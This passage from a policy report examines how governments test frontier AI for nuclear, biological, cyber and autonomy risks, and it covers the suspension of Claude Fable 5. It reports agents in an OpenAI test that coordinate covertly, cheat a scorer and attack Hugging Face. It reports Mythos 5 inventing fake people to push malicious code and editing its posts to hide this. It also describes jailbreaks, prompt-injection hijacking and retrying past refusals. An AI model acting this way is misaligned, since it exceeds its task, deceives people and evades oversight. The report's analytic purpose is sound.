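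Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. In a set of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 4 percent. Even a rate of 1 percent would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million innocent conversations.

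The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current affairs. A second system, which analyzes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

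The classifier is a safeguard, so its scores don't measure whether Claude could help someone build a bomb. Only the NNSA's secret red-teaming tests that. Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but its announcement did not name any developer that had adopted it.

### Other work at the national laboratories

OpenAI also has close ties to the laboratories, though much of the work consists of the government using its models. In early 2025 the company agreed to give about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. The uses include securing nuclear materials and reducing the risk of nuclear war, and OpenAI researchers with security clearances help review these uses. Government testers could also discuss secret results with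 those researchers.

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, have also built a prototype model trained on data that they can't share even with one another. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* quotes the project lead, Siva Rajamanickam, as saying that commercial models often do badly on the NNSA's questions because they weren't trained on this data. This is only mildly reassuring, because the laboratories maintain a modern arsenal, and a model could do badly on their questions but still help someone build a much cruder device.

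FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that in 2026 the NNSA approved its first cloud computing environment for secret and Restricted Data, developed with Amazon Web Services. The environment is for scientific research, but a similar one would make it easier to run a commercial model in the same place as the classified answers. There is more money for building AI than for testing it. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to develop models with industry and the laboratories, many times what CAISI gets.

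### Biology on paper

Building a nuclear weapon takes uranium or plutonium, which governments guard, but someone can make a biological weapon with ordinary laboratory equipment, so the main obstacle is often skill. Testers of biological risk therefore have less need for secret information to check a model's answers against, and more need to see what people can do with the model's help. Three kinds of test provide evidence of this, and each gives better evidence than the last but costs more.

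The cheapest test is a set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the nonprofit SecureBio and others, asks 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, and the questions are meant to be impossible to answer with a web search. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 percent in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent, about the same as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

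The experts' 22 percent score understates their knowledge. Each question includes several statements, and experts get credit only if they identify every true one. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74 percent of the time would get all five right only about 22 percent of the time (0.74⁵). The comparison with models is still fair because they took the test in the same format, but it covers only written advice.

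The next kind of test gives people a model and a longer problem to solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. With several mid-2025 models, the beginners were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Almost 90 percent of the beginners reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards.

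Only 57 people took part, and ten of them did all the multiple-choice and written tasks. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners had ample time, so the comparison favors the beginners. But the gap between beginners with and without AI is too large to dismiss.

Models working alone often did better than beginners who used them. On the virology test, the beginners scored 28 percent, while o3, one of the models they could use, scored 43.8 percent. The beginners must have asked the wrong questions or rejected some correct answers. The same weakness would matter more in a laboratory, where a person has to carry out the advice and notice when it is wrong.

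### Biology in the laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a small laboratory trial of OpenAI models. OpenAI had announced that it would study how GPT-4o's voice and vision could guide people doing laboratory work. An early version often gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none, so the researchers switched to o1, a text-based reasoning model. OpenAI supplied the models, and Los Alamos designed and paid for the study, according to the laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025).

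Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which made the comparison even less clear.

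A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked in the same laboratory building for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no technical instruction.

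The participants had five tasks, which together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus, and the judges did not know which group had produced each result. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI managed this, or 5.2 percent, compared with five of the 76 without it, or 6.6 percent. The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse, and so few people succeeded in either group that the result is also poor evidence that AI doesn't help. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

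The other results mostly favoured the AI group. On the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step must already have passed the earlier ones.

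Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success, but a modest increase is more likely, and AI is unlikely to have multiplied the chance by much more than 2.6 on average. The estimate is weaker because the researchers planned this analysis after seeing the results.

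The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, helped fund the study and had a seat on its advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure in advance.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, calls it a snapshot of AI at that time. GPT-5 did not arrive until 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

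The reason the beginners failed affects how quickly the result will go out of date. If they lacked practical skill, a better chatbot would not help much. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique. But SecureBio and the RAND Corporation later studied the conversations and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, according to a November 2026 summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, so beginners could do better with them even without more practical skill. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

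Sceptics reply that laboratory work is only part of making a bioweapon. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* argues that an attacker must complete a long series of steps, most of them physical, and that AI helps substantially only with the first. If there are seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 percent.

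The overall chance of success then depends on how many of the seven steps AI improves. If AI makes one step 1.42 times as likely to succeed, raising its chance from 50 to 71 percent, the overall chance is still only about 1.1 percent. If it does the same for all seven, the overall chance is 0.71⁷, or about 9 percent, nearly twelve times as high as without AI. The trial doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because it didn't test obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or using the weapon.

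It also reveals little about trained teams. An experienced biologist can recognize a bad answer and ask a better question, and already has the practical skills that the beginners lacked. In 2024 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biologists and 50 students with written plans. The biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's later written trials found larger gains for people with doctorates. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes that made one common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. This shows how much a skilled team might gain on a single step, but it is one success reported by a company, without a comparison of teams with and without AI.

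### Chemical weapons

Researchers often group chemical weapons with biological, radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN, as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) does. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds also cover chemical and biological weapons together. But a tester can't assume that a result for one kind of weapon applies to another.

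Unlike a virus, a chemical cannot multiply after its release, so an attacker who wants to poison many people has to make enough of it. A test should therefore measure the quantity and purity that people produce, as well as whether they produce any. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a similar test for an attacker who wants to use a toxin on particular people, with volunteers making a harmless substitute. Keeping volunteers safe would be harder than in the virus trial, because beginners can hurt themselves with ordinary chemicals. Having specialists grade written plans is safer, but it raises the same doubts as written tests in biology.

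### Whom to test for

Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries that "malicious (but otherwise average) people" could rent a powerful AI. He also thinks AI could let experts do more damage. Those who want to test mainly whether AI helps beginners point out how many beginners there are. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told TIME that past attempts to make biological weapons often failed because the attackers lacked expertise, which a model can now supply to almost anyone.

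Others are more worried about people who already have some of the skills. Olvera notes that teams with decades of experience and institutional support have done most of the past work on biological weapons. A skilled group is much closer to success, so a little help could be enough.

Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose there are 1,000 malicious beginners, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and five skilled groups, each with a 1 in 50 chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 from the beginners and 0.1 from the groups. If AI doubles everyone's chances, it adds 0.01 expected attacks from the beginners and 0.1 from the groups. But if it multiplies the beginners' chances by 100, the expected number from beginners rises to one. Testing how much AI helps beginners makes most sense if AI can greatly increase what they can do, and the 2025 trial found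 no sign of that.

The choice affects almost every part of a test:

| | Beginners | State programmes and other skilled groups |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Students and members of the public | Experienced scientists, some with security clearances |
| Safeguards | On and off, since most beginners would use a commercial service | Off, since a state might steal a model or train its own |
| Tools | Ordinary chatbots | Specialized biology models, automated laboratories and custom software |
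| Main measure | How many people complete the task | Time saved, quality of the result and specialists no longer needed |
| Secret information | Useful for choosing the task | Essential for knowing where a particular programme is stuck |

Counting how many experts complete a task would be a poor way to measure how much AI helps them. If nine out of ten succeed without AI, AI can raise that only to ten out of ten, even if it cuts the work from a year to a month. Researchers at Los Alamos had a milder version of this problem because their task proved easier without AI than they wanted. They recommend adding obstacles that fit the threat, such as a time limit or missing materials.

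The case for government testing is much stronger when the concern is AI helping skilled groups than when it is AI helping beginners. A nonprofit ran the largest laboratory trial with beginners and didn't need classified intelligence to do it. Governments could pay for more such trials and publish the results. But testing whether a model could help a particular state's weapons programme requires classified intelligence and testers cleared to see it.

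Trained scientists working outside their own field fall between beginners and specialists. They have laboratory skills but lack specialist knowledge, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests AI could supply. They may gain more from AI than beginners, who can't use good advice, or specialists, who don't need it. A laboratory trial could compare how such scientists perform with and without a current model on a harmless task from a field they don't know. The trial would need no secret information, and success would be common enough to detect a difference with a modest number of volunteers.

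Sella Nevo of RAND says in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows which kind of attacker will exploit AI first, which is a reason to run more than one kind of trial. Britain may soon be able to run such trials at its AI Biosecurity Lab, but the lab would need a further mandate to measure how much AI helps an attacker, because its announced work is on detecting biological threats and developing vaccines and treatments. The government committed £100 million to the lab in autumn 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic each promised £100 million in credits for using their models, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*.

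## Testing foreign models and agents that exceed their instructions

A developer's safety review poorly covers foreign models and agents that exceed their instructions, because the developer tests only its own models and looks mainly at what customers might do with them. If it catches a customer trying to make a weapon, it can refuse to help and close the account, but it can do neither if the customer downloads a foreign rival's model instead. Its filters are also little use if a model attacks someone without any customer asking it to.

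### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI started with DeepSeek, the company whose R1 model had set off a rapid rise in the use of Chinese AI. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other agencies.

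| What CAISI measured | What it found | Who most needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model solved over 20 percent more hacking and software tasks than DeepSeek V3.1 | Officials who want to know what an attacker could do |
| Cost | One American model cost 35 percent less than V3.1 for similar performance | Buyers |
| Hijacking | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow a stranger's malicious instructions | Organizations that let the model act on their systems |
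| Jailbreaking | The same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models | Businesses that offer the model to the public |
| Censorship | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives | Readers, and officials who worry about propaganda |

Only the ability scores bear directly on what an attacker could do with DeepSeek's models. The jailbreaking result adds little here, because someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

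Hijacking is a more serious problem for a country whose companies use the model. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending email or running programs. A hijacker takes control of it by planting instructions in something it will read. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. A hospital that used such an agent would give strangers a way into its systems. But CAISI's summary gives only the ratio, which would be the same for 12 percent against 1 percent as for 60 percent against 5, though the first would be much less alarming.

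Lutnick presented the results as a victory, saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The obvious objection is that a measurement agency was advertising domestic products. That suspicion is reasonable because CAISI has a duty to help American industry and labels Chinese models "adversary AI", a term that South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted.

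CAISI's finding on cost is the easiest to attack, because it depends on which American model CAISI chose. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* made a different comparison. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Both findings can be right, because the two evaluations used different models and tasks, but a buyer who had read only CAISI's headline would have a poor idea of DeepSeek's prices.

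The objection is much weaker against the ability scores. In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, alongside results for the earlier models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of these models solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | gpt-oss (open-weight) | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
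| Hacking (Cybench) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

CAISI reported that Kimi beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests and that both Chinese models beat OpenAI's open-weight model at software engineering. It probably would not have published these results if it only wanted to promote American products. The scores also give readers grounds to question CAISI's wording. CAISI called Kimi "only a modest improvement" over V3.1, but Kimi scored almost 14 points higher on CVE-Bench.

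CAISI also asked Kimi political questions in four languages. When asked in Chinese, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English, so a tester who worked only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

Nothing in CAISI's results on Chinese models supports the charge that it promotes American ones as strongly as its silence about American models does. Publishing only the faults of foreign models makes CAISI look partial, even if every score is correct.

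### How long defenders have

Defenders most need to know when foreign open-weight models will match the abilities of today's best closed models. UK AISI estimated this for hacking by finding closed models with similar scores and counting the months between release dates.

The Chinese model GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. In UK AISI's tests, it did about as well on 70 single-skill tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but got only about as far on simulated networks as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the single-skill tasks. UK AISI therefore put the open-weight models' lag at four to seven months. It is less confident in the longer figure because it has far fewer simulated networks than tasks. The real lag may also be slightly shorter because UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models.

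The lag matters because the developer of a closed model can give banks and power companies access to a new hacking skill while withholding it from strangers. Until an open-weight model has the same skill, those defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws that most attackers can't yet find as easily. OpenAI released Astra in early September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would end between January and April 2027. That is enough time to patch a lot of software, but far too little for the waterworks in the earlier example to replace their equipment.

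The lag can also be expressed as a difference in ability. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February, a model that is *m* months behind can handle tasks

2^(−*m*/4.7)

times as long as the leaders can. That is about 55 percent as long for a lag of four months and 36 percent for seven. An open-weight model that trails by half a year is therefore still useful to an attacker, especially one who can do the hardest steps without it.

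Defenders often have less time than the full lag. A power company that gets access to the closed model two months after release has two months less to prepare, and a state that steals the model doesn't have to wait at all.

The lag also varies by skill. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's eight-month estimate for overall ability, while UK AISI's five-month estimate for the same model family covers only hacking. People who defend networks should plan for the shorter lag. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, slightly further than Opus 4.6, which was five months older. But Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks based on real flaws in a browser component, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

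Refusals would not stop many attackers in the meantime. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but UK AISI got round this by asking again. Developers of open-weight models can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI reported in October that this worked well for models that deal with proteins, but that further training might undo it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to.

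OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program. It had reduced the models' safeguards but meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for others, reached the internet and looked for ways to cheat. The 198 tasks were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those the agents discussed.

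Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days investigating at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

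The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked. Within hours they could produce the right answers by cheating, but they reasoned that the program would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. Some agents recognized in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but joined the attack anyway.

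The agents took control of servers at Hugging Face and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the agents to the attack a day later. By the time the alarm went off, they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to catch the problem. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not realize what this meant and let the tests resume.

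METR's findings are good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI can prevent another attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation among the subjects the agreement did not cover. OpenAI also chose the dates and could remove any non-public information, although METR says it noted any important removals. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. METR also acknowledges that when it edited the report, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again.

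OpenAI had never meant to release the model that carried out most of the attack, so a review done only before product releases would not have covered it. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the activity.

### UK AISI's tests

Government testers had a similar problem in the same month. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. The institute had turned off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35 runs.

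In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used these fake identities to press a volunteer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it admitted that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented harm. The institute's general security monitoring caught the behavior after three days.

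The figures are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and it left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the rules. But UK AISI saw the same conduct in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", since the institute had turned off the filters and given the agents internet access. Those conditions explain why the agents were able to attack real targets, but not why a model would invent people to deceive a volunteer when its task was to break into a simulated network. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. UK AISI acknowledges that it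 did not specifically tell the agents to leave people on the internet alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. It also can't be sure when the agents recognized that the people were real.

In September, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra using simulated people and projects so that no one outside the test could be harmed. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters turned off, Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

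OpenAI, by contrast, concluded from its own tests that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, gives figures from one simulation of 54,218 tasks, which produced 34 of the more serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was about 0.06 percent, so the two tests put the model in very different situations. Astra may break the rules less often in ordinary work but more often when it is stuck on a hard hacking task. Even in the large simulation, it searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

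The increase from 6.3 to 29.2 percent could also partly reflect greater skill. Suppose both models try an unrequested attack in 40 percent of runs, but Astra succeeds in 73 percent of its attempts and Sol in 16 percent. Astra then completes attacks in about 29 percent of runs and Sol in about 6 percent, even though they are equally willing to attack. With separate figures for attempts and successes, a developer could tell whether to change the model's training. A potential victim has reason to worry about successful attacks whether they reflect willingness or skill.

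### National security or product quality

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack supports treating this behavior as a product defect. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some cheating, and it believes the agents tended to seek each other out because they were trained to work in teams. Only the developer can fix such causes. The attack also involved no enemy with secret methods, so a tester doesn't need an intelligence agency's knowledge to look for the problem.

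UK AISI wrote that an agent exceeding its instructions is "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". For a model as good at hacking as Astra, OpenAI wants safeguards against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorized actions.

The victim of an attack may not be able to tell whether a foreign government directed it or an AI agent exceeded its instructions. Five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's public admission that its agents were involved. If the target had been a government network during a crisis with China, officials might have spent those five days blaming Beijing. For this reason alone, a government can't treat the problem as purely commercial, even if a company's training methods caused it.

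Developers are still best placed to test how readily a model exceeds its instructions, because the tests depend on training records and large numbers of transcripts. But outsiders need to check their work, as OpenAI's missed warning in May shows. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents in which models exceed their instructions, and wants independent researchers to investigate the worst ones or at least review the company's investigation. The White House Accord leaves this checking to auditors that the companies will probably choose.

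Governments are better placed than developers to find out what a runaway agent could do to the country. They can build copies of important networks, release an agent into them, and see how far it gets and whether the defenders recognize what is attacking them. They can also compare companies. UK AISI already attacks the internal monitors that several developers use to catch misbehaving agents, and it has found cheating in all its own tests of hacking skill. But Lutnick left autonomous behavior off his list of priorities for CAISI, so its mandate for this work is less clear.

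Government testers can also cause the harm they are testing for. UK AISI let its agents use the internet because the risk had seemed acceptable with weaker models, and it did not reconsider in time. It has since decided to require staff to justify internet access for each test and to have a person or an automated system monitor the agents while they run.

### Models that armed forces and spies use

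When the customer is an army or an intelligence service, product quality is largely a matter of national security. Apollo Research argued in 2025 that the government should check whether the models its armed forces and intelligence agencies use show signs of pursuing aims other than their users'. Trump's NSPM-11 also calls for systems that people can control.

An NSA officer might ask Mythos to list the weaknesses in a foreign network without wanting it to break in. If Mythos did break in, the other country would have no reason to believe that the agent had acted on its own.

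A developer's tests may not cover such uses well. Military hackers would probably want the filters that block hacking turned off, as they were in UK AISI's tests, and would give the agent long and difficult tasks. On a classified network, the developer may not be able to monitor the agent. A good record with ordinary customers is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave under these conditions.

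The agency could test the model on a copy of its own network before using it. Testers should include some impossible tasks to see whether the agent reports that it can't complete them or looks for a way around the rules. The network should include systems that the agent can reach but has orders to leave alone, and the testers should sometimes tell the agent to stop halfway through a task. They should count the agent's failed attempts to exceed its instructions as well as its successful ones.

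Such tests need many runs, because even rare violations matter to an agency that uses agents constantly. At Astra's rate in the simulation of 54,218 tasks, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. If an agent's true violation rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent runs would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent only at about 3,000 runs, so a test of 122 runs could easily miss the problem.

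The agency should also test for hijacking, since an enemy could make an otherwise well-behaved agent misbehave by planting text where the agent will read it. CAISI's DeepSeek tests included hijacking, and according to NIST, CAISI has agreed to evaluate AI for the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. CAISI could run the same tests on American models before an agency buys them.

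## What should follow from a test result

If an agent kept breaking its instructions in CAISI's tests, the agency planning to buy it could choose another. A government has a harder choice when it finds a danger in a model that millions of people use or soon will. It can tell the developer, warn the likely targets, delay the release, restrict who may use the model, or forbid its release.

The right response depends on the danger. If a model can help ordinary hackers shut down a waterworks, as in the earlier example, new filters only prevent the developer's own customers from using it that way, while a warning helps waterworks prepare for attacks that use any model. A 30-day delay may give waterworks time to disconnect their pumps from the internet, but not to replace the pumps.

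| Response | What US authorities can do | What UK authorities can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer | CAISI can report a flaw but can't order a repair | UK AISI can report a flaw but can't order a repair |
| Warn defenders | CISA can warn anyone, and can order civilian federal agencies to act | The NCSC can warn anyone |
| Delay release | Officials can ask | Officials can ask |
| Restrict users | The Commerce Department can demand export licences, on disputed legal grounds | Ministers can control exports of sensitive technology, but under laws that nobody wrote with access to AI models in mind |
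| Forbid release | No law made for the purpose, though export controls have had nearly the same effect | No law made for the purpose |

Executive Order 14409 made the government's early access to new models voluntary, and Trump ruled out using the order's testing section to require licences for them. Ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law, and Anthropic took two models off the market.

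### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as the public version of Mythos 5, with extra filters to stop people from using it for hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had given officials notice several times and that they did not object. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person also close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

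Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round some of the filters, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem during a White House call on another subject, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. Officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

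The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of what happened on 12 June. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and wouldn't describe the threat. An official said the talks had begun early that morning, so Anthropic may have had more warning than its source suggests, but still only hours.

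At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, it needed a licence to give any "foreign person" anywhere access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and it risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Export law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone that night.

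*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The order also disrupted the government's own work, because the NSA had been using the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

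Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that outside and internal testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic thought no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything new if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model. Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe models, through a clear, fair and transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

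### The evidence behind the order

Lutnick gave a legal reason in his letter but no evidence. He cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models. Anthropic says officials told it about the jailbreak only orally.

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's findings comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic's account is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no added capability.

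Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had only asked for the kind of help that defenders need. Anthropic had selected her to receive the report, but more than 80 security executives and experts also signed a letter supporting the company.

Officials did not consider other models national security threats, one told Axios, because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a gap in Fable 5's filters matters even if the first thing to get through is harmless, because something harmful might also get through. The concern is reasonable, but Amazon's report does little to support it, since the jailbreak apparently worked for only one kind of task.

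Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, reported a more worrying result on 9 June. He wrote that within hours of getting access, his team could make Fable 5 answer malicious questions, and that after two more days they could sometimes make it carry out several steps of a malicious task. He called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which found no clear sign that the result had influenced the order. If officials did rely on the result, they could have told Anthropic, because Davies had already published it.

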